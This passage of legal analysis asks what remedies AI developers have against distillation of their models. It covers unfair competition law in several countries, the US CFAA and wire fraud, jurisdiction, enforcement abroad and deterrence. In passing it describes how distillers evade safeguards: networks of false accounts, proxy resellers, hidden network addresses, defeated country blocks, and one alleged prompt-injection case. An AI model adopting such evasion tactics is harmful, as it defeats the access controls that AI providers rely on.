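In 2022 South Korea adopted a data clause much like Japan's, but it also has a far broader catch-all clause. Since 2014 its Unfair Competition Prevention and Trade Secret Protection Act has forbidden a business to use, for its own trade and without permission, an outcome that another produced through substantial investment or effort. The ban applies only if the use violates fair commercial practices or competition order and harms the other's economic interests.

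In 2020 South Korea's Supreme Court applied the clause to Golfzon, a company that had recreated real golf courses in its indoor simulators. The court held that the owners could sue over the courses' overall appearance because their investment had produced it, even if the designers held copyright in the layouts. In 2021 a Seoul court ordered the travel app GoodChoice to pay its rival Yanolja 1 billion won (roughly $850,000) for systematically collecting lodging data from Yanolja's servers, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2022.

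South Korea's catch-all clause is probably the easiest for a developer to use when its model has been distilled. The clause requires neither a copied file nor stored data, and a model's abilities are plainly the outcome of investment. The dispute would be about fairness, and Korean courts consider whether the outcome is free for anyone to use, whether the two businesses compete, and whether the new product can replace the old one. A distiller that had lied to get access would find it hard to show fair practice, while one that had trained on a public dataset would have a good chance.

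### Switzerland and Germany

Article 5(c) of Switzerland's unfair competition act comes closest to a literal ban on reaping without sowing. It forbids a business to take over another's marketable work "as such" by technical reproduction, without reasonable effort of its own, and exploit it. For example, a business may not photograph the pages of a competitor's book and sell the copies.

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court interpreted the effort requirement in a 2005 case about a search program that copied property advertisements from other websites. It compared what both sides had spent, considered whether the first company had already recovered its costs, and found no violation. A distiller would rely on that comparison because it may have spent millions on computing, engineers and data. It also sells a new model, not the teacher's answers. A developer could meet the "as such" requirement if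 a rival sold the teacher's answers as a dataset or ran the teacher's stolen weights, but ordinary distillation seems to fall outside the article.

Under German law, companies are generally free to imitate each other's products. Section 4 of the Act against Unfair Competition makes imitation unlawful only in particular circumstances, such as when a company misleads buyers about a product's origin, unreasonably exploits the original's reputation, or dishonestly obtained the knowledge or documents it needed for the copy. A developer whose model was distilled would rely on the last of these. It would have to show that its model has a distinctive character in the market, that the distiller's model imitates the features that give it that character, and that the distiller got what it needed through deceit. False accounts would help to prove the deceit. It would be harder to show that one general-purpose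 chatbot imitates another and doesn't merely perform as well, because the law is meant to encourage rivals to match each other's performance. A developer that succeeded could claim the distiller's profits or a reasonable license fee instead of its own losses.

The same section forbids deliberate obstruction of competitors. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered whether a travel website had broken this rule by searching Ryanair's flights automatically, against the airline's terms. It held that ignoring the terms was not enough to count as obstruction, but suggested that bypassing a technical barrier might be. The ruling favors a developer that blocks whole regions and closes suspicious accounts over one that relies only on its terms. In 2010 the court had refused to let a football association stop a website from showing short clips of amateur matches, and declined to use the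 act's general clause to protect the association's investment.

No court in any of these countries appears to have ruled on distillation. The closest rulings concern copied models, scraped data or imitated products.

| Country | Main rule | What a distilled developer would have to prove | Closest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Hot news misappropriation under state law | Costly, time-sensitive information; free riding; direct competition; a serious threat to the product; no preemption | *Barclays* (2011), for the website |
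| China | General clause (Article 2) | A competitive interest built by investment; conduct against business ethics; harm | *Douyin* (2025), for the model's developer |
| China | Data provision (Article 13) | Lawfully held data; fraud or a bypassed barrier; harm | Weibo data case, for the platform |
| Japan | Shared data with limited access | Accumulated data supplied to specific customers; wrongful acquisition or use | North Korean films (2011), for the user, under tort law |
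| South Korea | Catch-all clause | An outcome of substantial investment; unfair use in business; harm | Golfzon (2020), for the course owners |
| Switzerland | Article 5(c) | Marketable work taken over as such by technical means, without reasonable effort | Property advertisements (2005), for the copier |
| Germany | Imitation and obstruction (section 4) | A distinctive product, imitated with dishonestly obtained knowledge; or deliberate obstruction | Ryanair (2014), for the travel site |

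### The risk to ordinary competition

Every company that follows another into a market saves money by learning from it, and takes some of its customers if it succeeds. If a developer could win a case by showing only that it had invested and lost customers, a court could condemn almost any imitation. A general clause also gives companies little warning of what is unlawful, because "business ethics" has no settled meaning in a new industry. A large developer might frighten off a small rival just by threatening to sue. Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, calls distillation largely uncharted by US law and argues that this uncertainty itself has a chilling effect. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, asks whether distillation is just healthy competition, and suspects that Anthropic's complaint is part of a wider effort to control how outside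 tools connect to its models.

Chinese judges weigh the effects in each case. In a case over software that automatically grabbed concert tickets, a Beijing court considered the extra load on the ticket platform, the loss to ordinary buyers, and the software's lack of any real innovation. The casebook's commentary on that ruling treats freedom to compete as the rule and restriction as the exception, and would condemn conduct only if its harm clearly exceeds its benefits. This test is sensible, but it doesn't assure developers of winning. Distilled models are cheaper and many have open weights, so a judge who considered consumers' interests might well find that the benefits were greater. The developer would have to argue that copying by rivals will reduce research in the long term, which is difficult to prove in a single case.

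A narrower approach is to base liability on how the distiller gained access to the model. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) argues that the legal stakes depend on how someone accessed the teacher model and on the limits governing that access. The data provisions in China, Japan and South Korea apply a similar idea. They don't prohibit a company from openly studying a rival's product and building a better one, but they do prohibit lying to get past a barrier. A business can tell in advance which it is doing. However, a rule about dishonest access does little against a company that finds the teacher model's answers in a public dataset, which was the main gap that unfair competition law seemed able to close.

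US developers have their own reason to prefer the narrower rule. A developer that persuaded a court in Beijing or Seoul to punish free riding in general would give websites there an argument against its crawlers. It could avoid this by suing only over the false accounts. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that taking curated material on a large scale to train AI can itself be unfair competition, even where copyright law permits the training. Douyin won RMB 5 million from a company that had copied more than 50,000 short videos and their comments, and the Beijing courts condemned the copying whether a program or a person had done it.

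## Computer-access and fraud law against false accounts

The data provisions in China, Japan and South Korea penalize businesses that use deception to get past a barrier. The United States has had a somewhat similar law since 1986, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress wrote to deal with hackers. Some lawyers think it gives developers their best claim, because it concerns how the distiller gained access rather than what it learned. Sokhansanj, who doubts that distillation takes a trade secret, calls the CFAA a more promising route. Variant's *License to Distill* treats getting a model's answers and training on them as separate steps, and finds the stronger claims in the first. Variant, a venture capital firm, thinks Anthropic has a strong claim against the Chinese companies, even though the firm wants distillation to remain available to challengers.

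A developer suing over access does not have to prove that the distiller trained a model. Copyright law does not preempt the claim either, because the CFAA is a federal law.

### Two offenses

Section 1030 of Title 18 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to "exceed authorized access", and obtain information by doing so. The law covers practically every computer connected to the internet. People who suffer losses can also sue.

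The first offense concerns outsiders who have no permission to use the computer. The second concerns people who have permission but use that access to obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain". Prosecutors used to read the second offense to cover anyone who used a computer for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, a customer who queried a model to train a rival would be a criminal.

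The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had agreed to look up a license plate in a police database for about $5,000. He was allowed to use the database, but not for this purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because the second offense covers only people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them. It described both offenses as a question of whether a gate is up or down, and a user's motive doesn't matter once access is allowed.

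In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether a limit on computer access has to be technical, like a password, or can also be set by a contract or policy. In August 2025 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that employees with legitimate access did not violate the CFAA by breaking their employer's computer rules, because there was no evidence of "code-based hacking" (Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025)).

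### Public pages, stop letters and borrowed identities

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit let hiQ keep collecting data from LinkedIn members' public profiles while the case went on, even though LinkedIn had sent it a letter telling it to stop. The court seriously doubted that a person could lack "authorization" to read pages open to anyone with a web browser.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) involved accounts behind a login. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and Facebook users had given it permission to use theirs. Facebook sent Power a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its network address, but Power switched addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that Power was liable because it continued after the letter, and that breaking Facebook's terms would not have been enough by itself. It added that getting around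 a blocked address would not be enough by itself either, since a blocked user may not realize that the site has withdrawn permission.

The third case concerned false identities. Guy Cuomo helped run companies that found out where debtors worked and sold the information for about $90 a person. His staff opened accounts in the debtors' names on New York State's public website and started unemployment claims with their social security numbers, which revealed the employer. When states blocked the companies' network address, the staff hid it. Anyone with an email address could open an account, so Cuomo argued that there was no gate. Kearse (2025), in *USA v. Cuomo*, rejected this for the Second Circuit, because the state released employment records only to people who proved who they were, and Cuomo had bypassed that check. Because the check was part of the software, the court did not have to decide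 whether a contract can also be a gate.

Cuomo received 45 months in prison, but 24 of those were for aggravated identity theft, which requires using a real person's identity. A distiller that opens accounts for invented customers would not face that charge.

### Four distillers

A paying customer that uses its real name and breaks the ban on training rivals has probably not violated the CFAA, because the developer gave it access and *Van Buren* makes its purpose irrelevant. The developer might try to change this with a clause that ends a customer's permission automatically when it starts to distill. *United States v. Eddings* (Ambro, 2025) leaves a little room for this approach. After resigning from a charity, a woman kept reading a board member's email through a link the charity had not disabled. The Third Circuit overturned her accomplice's conviction because the charity had done nothing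 to withdraw permission and no contract tied permission to the job. A contract that did so might have changed the result. But the developer's clause would turn a breach of standard terms into a crime, which courts have tried to avoid since *Van Buren*. Under the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, prosecutors do not treat a breach of terms as automatically ending permission.

The developer has a much stronger case against a customer that returns under a new name after being banned. *Power Ventures* and *Eddings* both treat access after the owner has withdrawn permission as unauthorized. The difficulty is proving that the distiller knew permission had been withdrawn. According to Just Security, when Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it reported, others replaced them within hours. If software closes an account in the name of an invented customer, it's unclear whether the company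 behind it has been notified, particularly if a contractor ran the account. Once a developer has identified a distiller, it can easily fix this by sending the company a letter that withdraws permission for every account the company controls, directly or through others. It would then be much easier to treat any later account as unauthorized. The letter would have less effect on a chatbot that anyone can use without logging in, because of *hiQ*.

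The law is less clear where a distiller uses a false identity to get past a country block and the developer has never banned it. The distiller can't argue that it had permission and misused it, because the developer would never have given permission to a company in that country. *Cuomo* helps the developer if the distiller defeated a real identity check, such as by submitting forged documents. But Cuomo sought other people's records, while the distiller gets answers that the developer sells to anyone in a permitted country.

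The distiller would rely on *Sandvig v. Barr*, filed in 2016 by academics who wanted to create fictitious users to test job websites for discrimination. In 2020 the US District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that breaking a website's terms in this way is not a crime under the CFAA, although the same judge had suggested in 2018 that creating fictitious accounts might be. A customer who merely selects "Singapore" from a list of countries is closer to those academics than to Cuomo, whereas the reverse is true of someone who passes a document check with another person's passport. Developers that check identities more carefully therefore strengthen their legal case as well as their security.

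A distiller that uses a reseller's account may never have dealt with the developer. If the developer has already told the distiller to stay away, using that account doesn't help, because the Ninth Circuit said in *Power Ventures* (2016) that getting a third party to help with access is no excuse. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the same court upheld the conviction of a man whose associates had borrowed a former colleague's login after their employer canceled their own logins. If the developer has sent no such warning, the distiller can say that it used a working account with the holder's consent, which looks more like sharing a password than hacking.

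A company that buys a file of stored answers could be liable for helping to bring about someone else's unlawful access, even though it never accessed the developer's computers itself. In 2024 a jury in Delaware found Booking.com liable for inducing another company to enter restricted parts of the airline Ryanair's website. The developer will often have an easier case against the reseller, especially if the reseller kept opening accounts under invented names after repeated bans.

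### Proving a loss of $5,000

A company that sues under the CFAA usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The statute defines loss as the reasonable cost of responding to the offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, plus lost revenue and other costs that result from an interruption of service. A distiller pays for the model's answers and rarely interrupts the service, so the developer can't count revenue from customers it later loses to the distilled model.

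That leaves the cost of finding the accounts and shutting them out. According to Variant, some courts accept the cost of investigating an intrusion and strengthening defenses, while others require harm to the computer systems themselves. In the Ryanair case, the jury put the airline's loss at exactly $5,000, and the judge threw out the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved a loss of that size. A developer should therefore record the hours its staff spend on each campaign, separately from routine security work.

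Even a developer that proves its loss would recover little. Suppose the hypothetical company saved $30 million by using 10,000 false accounts, and the developer spent 15 minutes of staff time on each account at $100 an hour. The developer's loss would be $250,000, less than 1% of the saving. Facebook won about $80,000 from Power Ventures. A court order against further access is a more valuable remedy, because a distiller that ignores it can be held in contempt.

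California's own computer-access law is easier to use because it has no $5,000 minimum, and it allows punitive damages in cases of fraud. In September 2025 a federal judge let a celebrity-biography website proceed under this law against a company that had allegedly bypassed technical measures to copy the site's data (Bloomberg Law's *Celebrity Birthday Data-Theft Claim Advances in Copyright Suit* (2025)).

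### Wire fraud

Wire fraud is the federal crime of using interstate or international communications in a scheme to obtain money or property through lies that matter to the victim's decision. Prosecutors don't have to prove unauthorized access to a computer. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years, compared with five for a first offense of obtaining information for profit under the CFAA. Prosecutors sometimes bring both charges, as they did against Paige Thompson, whom they accused of taking data from companies' cloud storage (*United States v. Thompson*, US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022).

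The lie about identity clearly matters if the developer refuses customers from the distiller's country. A distiller would argue that it defrauded nobody because it paid full price, but the Supreme Court weakened that defense in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). The Court held that obtaining money or property by a material lie is fraud even if the defendant did not intend the victim to lose money. The defendant in that case was a contractor that won painting work on public projects by lying about its suppliers.

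The harder question in a wire fraud case is whether the distiller obtained property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that depriving someone of information they need to make a business decision does not count as depriving them of property. A distiller would argue that it deprived the developer only of the chance to choose its customers. Prosecutors would respond that it also obtained answers and computing time, which the developer sells. The prosecutors' argument seems stronger, but no court appears to have considered wire fraud in a distillation case.

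Only prosecutors can bring the charge. A developer can sue for ordinary fraud under state law, but would again have to show what it lost because of the lie.

### No suits or charges so far

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have sued a distiller or a seller of accounts, and US prosecutors have announced no charges against either. In June, Tishler, the trade secret litigator, told *The New York Times* that it was not clear whether distillation was illegal (Beck Reed Riden).

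The closest civil cases are OpenEvidence's suits against Pathway and Doximity. The Pathway suit included a CFAA claim over the borrowed medical identification number. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* describes a similar claim against Doximity, whose AI director allegedly posed as a gastroenterologist. Neither suit reached a verdict.

Prosecutors have brought charges over other alleged transfers of US AI technology to China. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers there in violation of export controls, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One of the three was a US citizen, whereas the accused distillers are mostly in China. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says that campaigns using thousands of false accounts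 likely violate the CFAA, but that the United States often can't enforce criminal law against people abroad.

The lack of cases doesn't show that the claims are weak. Prosecutors can keep an indictment sealed until they make an arrest, and Anthropic says it shares intelligence about misuse with the authorities where appropriate (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). A company generally has two years to sue under the CFAA, so there is still time to sue over the campaigns disclosed in 2026. But a lawsuit might force a developer to explain how it linked thousands of accounts to one company, which could help distillers hide better, and the small damages hardly justify that risk.

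### Distillers that tell the truth

Access and fraud law does nothing about a rival that opens accounts in its own name, pays its bills and trains on the answers. xAI may be such a rival, since the reports of Musk's testimony mention no false accounts. The answers are just as useful for training a student model whether or not the customer lied, so these laws only partly help a developer that mainly wants to protect its investment. Variant also points to companies that train on open Chinese models. These companies may benefit indirectly from a US developer's work without using its service.

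A developer that discovers an honest distiller can ban it and send it a letter, and any further access would then probably be unauthorized. But the CFAA doesn't stop the distiller from continuing to train on everything it collected before the letter arrived.

Sokhansanj thinks the law should leave honest distillers alone, because a rule against learning from a model's answers would protect the leading companies from competition. Michelle Lopes Maldonado takes a similar view, although she considers distillation a real threat to national security. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, she asks Congress to define the wrong as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, since terms of service vary between companies and change often. Her definition would cover the campaigns Anthropic describes. It would not cover a company that hires an honest customer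 in a permitted country to collect the answers, unless the customer lied to the developer about how they would be used.

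## Suing a distiller in another country

Most of the companies that US developers accuse of distillation are in China, which makes every private claim harder. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026), but OpenAI does not appear to have sued. A lawsuit would have to get through several stages, and failing at any one could leave the developer with nothing.

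### Identifying the defendant

Distillers rarely connect to a US model under their own names. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes commercial proxy services that run networks of false accounts for them. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones to hide the pattern.

A developer can begin a US lawsuit against unnamed defendants and ask the judge for subpoenas to companies that dealt with them, such as card processors and cloud hosts. These subpoenas produce only records kept within reach of a US court. A proxy seller abroad that takes payment through a Chinese app leaves few such records.

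In a civil case, the developer has to show only that it has probably named the right company, but public accusations have not settled even that. After the White House said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). A developer can file its logs under seal, so a judge could see more evidence than the public has, but the distiller's lawyers would normally see the logs too.

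Some distillers buy other people's conversations with a model instead of opening accounts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct access. The developer's logs then lead to the sellers, and the buyer doesn't appear in them.

### Jurisdiction and service

A US court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the defendant. The easiest way to get it is through the defendant's consent, which developers' terms usually include by choosing courts or arbitrators in California. But a company that bought access through an unauthorized reseller will say it never accepted the terms.

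If the distiller has not consented to the court's jurisdiction, the developer must show that the distiller aimed its conduct at the place where the court sits and that the claim arises from that conduct. For federal claims, such as trade secret theft and unauthorized access, a procedural rule lets the court count the distiller's contacts with the whole United States if no state's courts have jurisdiction over the distiller.

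The most useful precedent may be WhatsApp's suit against NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware reached about 1,400 phones through WhatsApp's service in 2019. Judge Phyllis Hamilton, in California, ruled that her court had jurisdiction because NSO had targeted WhatsApp's servers there. A distiller also sends requests to a US company's computers, and may lie to get answers. It would argue that it never chose which computers to use, since a developer may use a data center in Tokyo or Frankfurt to answer a request.

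The developer must then formally deliver the lawsuit to the distiller, a step called service. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention but objects to service by mail, so the developer has to go through the Chinese government. This can take many months, and the government may refuse if it thinks service would threaten its sovereignty or security. US judges have disagreed over whether email is an acceptable substitute. If the distiller has a US subsidiary that can accept the papers on its behalf, the convention doesn't apply.

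A contract can remove much of the difficulty of serving a defendant abroad. In *Rockefeller Technology Investments v. Changzhou Sinotype* (2020), a Chinese company had agreed to California jurisdiction and to receive notices by courier. It ignored the arbitration that followed, and the arbitrator awarded about $414 million against it. The California Supreme Court held that the parties had waived formal service, so the Hague Service Convention did not apply. A developer could put a similar clause in its terms, but would still have to prove that the distiller was a party to them. Notice sent to an email address that a reseller made up might not satisfy a judge.

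### Evidence that stays abroad

The distiller's computers hold the records that would show whether it trained on another model's answers. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving a foreign court data stored in China without official approval. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that such laws do not stop an American judge from ordering a party to produce evidence. The judge weighs the foreign government's interest and may penalize a party that refuses.

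NSO offered to let WhatsApp's side see its spyware's code only in Israel, and only through an Israeli citizen. Hamilton found this impracticable and, as a penalty, treated it as proved that the spyware had passed through WhatsApp's California servers. In December 2024 she held NSO liable for unauthorized access and breach of contract. A jury awarded about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. The suit had taken six years. The compensation was small because responding to an intrusion usually costs a company little, and it would be small in a distillation case for the same reason.

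NSO defended itself in court, but a Chinese company with no US business might not appear. The court could then accept the developer's factual claims about liability and enter a default judgment. The developer would still have to prove its losses, probably without the distiller's records.

### The reach of US trade secret law

US statutes normally apply only to conduct in the United States. The federal trade secret law has an exception, section 1837 of Title 18, which covers conduct abroad if the offender is American or if "an act in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States.

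The leading case is *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024). Hytera, a radio maker in Shenzhen, hired three engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought thousands of confidential documents and source code with them. Hytera used these to build radios it sold around the world. A jury awarded $209.4 million in compensation under the trade secret statute, based on worldwide sales (Samplin and Hart (2024), *Questions Linger About DTSA's Scope After Motorola Ruling*). It added twice that amount in exemplary damages, and the trial judge later reduced both. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the resulting $407 million (Collings, Mendell and Fox (2024), *7th Circ. Motorola Ruling Raises Stakes Of DTSA Litigation*).

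The engineers took the files in Malaysia, and Hytera developed the radios outside the United States. US trade secret law applied because Hytera marketed the radios at American trade shows. Mintz's *Trade Secret Thieves Beware* (2024) explains that once one such act has occurred, the owner can recover all the damage the offense caused, wherever the rest of it happened. On Motorola's copyright claim, the court refused damages for foreign sales because Motorola had not proved an infringement inside the United States to connect them to (Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality*).

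Courts outside the Seventh Circuit may not follow *Motorola*, and it doesn't bind the federal courts in California, where most developers would sue. Congress wrote section 1837 for criminal cases and added the right to sue to the same chapter in 2016. Hytera argued that "offense" in section 1837 meant a crime. *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2024) expresses surprise at how easily the court applied the criminal rule to civil suits, and describes the result as inconsistent with the Supreme Court's concerns about applying US law abroad.

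Courts do not seem to have settled whether a distiller's queries count as an act in the United States. Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou sends a prompt, a data center in Oregon generates the answer, and the engineer stores it in Hangzhou. The distiller would say that it acquired the answer in China. The developer has the better argument, because the statute requires only an act that furthers the offense, and making a computer in Oregon produce the material surely furthers it. The developer would need logs showing which data center answered. If the data center was in Asia, the developer could point instead to sales of the student model to US customers, which resemble Hytera's trade shows.

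Hytera's engineers took files that were plainly secret. Section 1837 extends the statute to some conduct abroad, but it does not make a chatbot's ordinary answers trade secrets.

### SAS Institute v. World Programming

A dispute over statistical software shows what can happen after a US company wins. The losing side's method was also strikingly close to distillation.

SAS Institute, in North Carolina, sells data analysis software, and its customers write their programs in SAS's own language. World Programming (WPL), a British company, wanted to sell cheaper software that could run the same programs. Between 2003 and 2009 it acquired at least a dozen copies of SAS's Learning Edition, a version that could process only limited data. To install it, users had to click "Yes" to a license that banned reverse engineering and allowed only "non-production" use (*SAS v. WPL*, Fourth Circuit, 2017).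 WPL's developers ran programs through both products, compared the outputs, and changed WPL's code so that its outputs matched SAS's more closely. They never saw SAS's source code.

SAS sued in England in September 2009 and in North Carolina four months later. The English court asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance, which held in *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2012) that copyright does not cover what a program does, its programming language, or the format of its data files, because protecting a program's functions would let a company monopolize ideas. It also held that licensees can use their EU right to test a program, which a contract can't remove, even for a purpose the license doesn't allow. SAS lost in England on both copyright and contract, and the judgment became final in 2014.

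SAS won its contract claim in North Carolina. WPL argued that "reverse engineering" meant only re-creating source code. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit consulted dictionaries and the rest of the clause and decided that the term covered what WPL had done (Internet Cases' *Reverse engineering of competitor's software cost company big* (2017)). An AI developer could use this ruling to argue that a general ban on reverse engineering covers distillation even if the terms don't mention training.

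In 2015 a jury also found that WPL had obtained the software by fraud and had violated North Carolina's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. It awarded $26.4 million for SAS's past and future lost profits from particular US customers who had switched to WPL. The state law tripled the award to $79.1 million. SAS also asked for an order stopping all of WPL's US sales, but the Fourth Circuit refused in 2017, partly because WPL would need the income to pay the award.

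WPL did not pay willingly, so SAS asked an English court to enforce only the compensatory $26.4 million. In 2018 the court refused to enforce any of it. According to Dickinson's *The Interference Paradox* (2020), Judge Sara Cockerill held that SAS was trying to reopen issues it had lost in England and that enforcement would offend public policy. She also applied Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which bars enforcement of multiplied damages. The Act also lets a British company recover the multiplied part of what it has paid, so Cockerill ruled that WPL could recover two-thirds of any sum SAS collected, although SAS had not yet received even its compensatory damages. SAS ignored the resulting English judgment of more than $5.4 million (GAVC Law's *SAS Institute v World Programming. A complicated enforcement saga continues* (2020)).

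Meanwhile a California court had assigned to SAS the money that certain customers outside Britain owed WPL. According to the Fourth Circuit's opinion on collection, *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (Wilkinson, 2020), an English judge then ordered SAS to stop parts of its collection effort in the United States. The order threatened fines and prison, and SAS had about 637 employees in Britain. SAS had collected $623,886 in the three months before the order. In the next two months it collected less than $40,000, while WPL received almost $600,000 and kept it. By then SAS had about $6 million in all, and the trial judge calculated that the full judgment would take 36 years to collect.

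The North Carolina court responded by forbidding WPL to license its software to new customers for use in the United States until it had paid, and by protecting money collected in the United States from the English clawback. The Fourth Circuit upheld both orders in March 2020. Two months later the English Court of Appeal partly relented, letting SAS pursue debts that WPL's US customers owed, but not debts that English law treats as located in Britain. Dickinson, a law professor at Oxford, criticized even this narrower restriction, arguing that a US court surely has an interest in directing a company that has fully taken part in its proceedings.

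The dispute over the money ended when the US software company Altair bought WPL. Altair paid the judgment in full, and on 3 March 2022, twelve years after SAS sued in North Carolina, the court lifted the ban on new US customers (Altair (2022)). Altair was listed in the United States and wanted to sell WPL's product there, so it had good reason to pay. WPL probably would not have paid the whole sum by itself.

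SAS also had advantages that an AI developer may lack. It knew who had copied its product, WPL had chosen to defend the case in North Carolina, and the two countries were close allies.

### Collecting in China

China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. A Chinese court may still enforce a U.S. judgment on the basis of reciprocity, as a court in Wuhan did in 2017 for a California judgment over a share purchase. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court, in force since 2022, made reciprocity easier to establish. It excludes foreign judgments on intellectual property and unfair competition, because that court considers those subjects tied to the country where the case arose. A trade secret judgment against a distiller would therefore be unlikely to be enforced. A judgment for breach of contract alone would have a better chance, if the Chinese court did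 not treat the dispute as one about intellectual property.

The guidance also allows courts to refuse the part of an award that clearly exceeds the actual loss. As SAS found in England, a foreign court may refuse to enforce multiplied damages at all.

Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad than court judgments, which gives developers an advantage if their terms provide for arbitration. China has been a party to the New York Convention since 1987, so its courts must enforce foreign arbitration awards unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as the lack of a valid arbitration agreement, lack of proper notice, or conflict with public policy. A Chinese court that wants to refuse a foreign award must refer the proposed refusal upward, ultimately to the Supreme People's Court.

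The distiller would presumably deny that it agreed to arbitrate. The developer could show that someone clicked to accept its terms, but the acceptance would be in the name of an invented customer or a reseller. The developer might persuade an arbitrator that the reseller acted for the distiller, then have to prove this again in a Chinese court. An award would also usually be for breach of contract, and the developers' own terms may limit those damages to a year's fees.

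On 1 May 2025 China brought in new State Council regulations on foreign-related intellectual property disputes. They require anyone who serves papers or gathers evidence in China for a foreign case to follow treaties and Chinese law, including the rules on data. They also allow the government to take countermeasures against countries that use intellectual property disputes as a pretext to hold China back, and Chinese companies may sue anyone who carries out or assists discriminatory measures taken on that pretext. An ordinary damages judgment is not obviously a discriminatory measure, but a US developer with staff or investments in China would have to consider the risk, especially if it sued a company that the White House had already accused. SAS had to consider its employees when WPL used the English courts in a similar way.

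A developer could instead sue in China under the rules on data and unfair competition. It would then avoid having to enforce a foreign judgment there, but it would probably recover too little to deter a large company.

### Import bans

Under section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, the US International Trade Commission can bar imports produced through unfair competition. The Commission doesn't award damages, but it has power over the goods at the border, so it doesn't need personal jurisdiction over the foreign company or assets to collect from.

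*TianRui v. International Trade Commission* (2011) suggests that an import ban could apply even if all the distillation took place abroad. Amsted, a US company, had licensed its secret process for casting railway wheels to foundries in China. TianRui, another Chinese company, hired nine employees from one of those foundries and used the process to make wheels for the US market. Although all the wrongdoing occurred in China, the Federal Circuit upheld the Commission's ban because the wheels were entering the United States and harming a business there. One judge dissented, arguing that Congress had not given the Commission power over conduct in China.

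Section 337 is hard for a developer to use because language models are not imported as physical goods. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a company in Pakistan designed digital models of teeth and sent the files to Texas, where its US affiliate used them to 3D-print plastic dental aligners. The Commission tried to ban the transmissions. The Federal Circuit held that section 337 covers only "articles", meaning material things, and not electronic data. Judge Pauline Newman dissented, arguing that trade law should keep up with how trade happens.

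A student model that Americans download, or use through an API, would therefore fall outside section 337. A phone, robot or car with the model already installed is a material thing, and the Commission could ban its import if the developer proved trade secret theft and a substantial injury to a US industry. The maker could get around the ban by shipping the product without the model and letting the buyer download it. Congress could close this gap by extending section 337 to data, but that change would also affect software, films and medical scans.

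### Calculating deterrence

These obstacles reduce the chance that a distiller ever pays. That chance is a × b, where a is the chance that the developer identifies the distiller and b is the chance that the developer then wins a judgment it can collect. As before, a company that cares only about money will stop if a × b × J is greater than G, where J is the judgment and G is the company's saving.

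Suppose the developer sues the hypothetical company that saved $30 million with 10,000 false accounts. Assume, generously, that the developer wins its whole trade secret claim and the court awards the $30 million plus the maximum exemplary damages, for a total of $90 million. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has brought such a case.

| Distiller | Identified (a) | Collectable judgment (b) | Expected loss |
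|---|---|---|---|
| No US assets or customers | 50% | 2% | $0.9 million |
| Some US customers, assets in China | 50% | 30% | $13.5 million |
| Large US business | 50% | 70% | $31.5 million |

Only the company with a large US business would expect to lose more than the $30 million it saved. The judgment would have to be $3 billion to deter the company with no US connection. Better detection would hardly help, because even if the developer could identify that company 90% of the time, the company would expect to lose only $1.6 million.

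A larger saving does not change the result if the judgment grows with it. If J is three times G, a × b has to exceed one-third whether distillation saved $30 million or $1 billion. Estimates of the real saving vary widely. Beck Reed Riden compares a reported development cost of more than $2 billion for GPT-5 with about $6 million for DeepSeek's R1, but the smaller figure covers only part of the computing, so the difference does not measure what distillation saved. If the developer wins only in contract, the judgment may not grow with the saving. With damages capped at the $2 million the hypothetical company paid in fees, even the distiller with a large US business would expect to lose only $700,000.

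Delay also weakens the deterrent. If a distiller can earn 10% a year on its money, paying a $90 million judgment after twelve years, as in SAS's case, is equivalent to paying about $29 million at the start. Ignoring interest on the judgment, distillation would then be slightly profitable even for a company certain to be identified and to pay.

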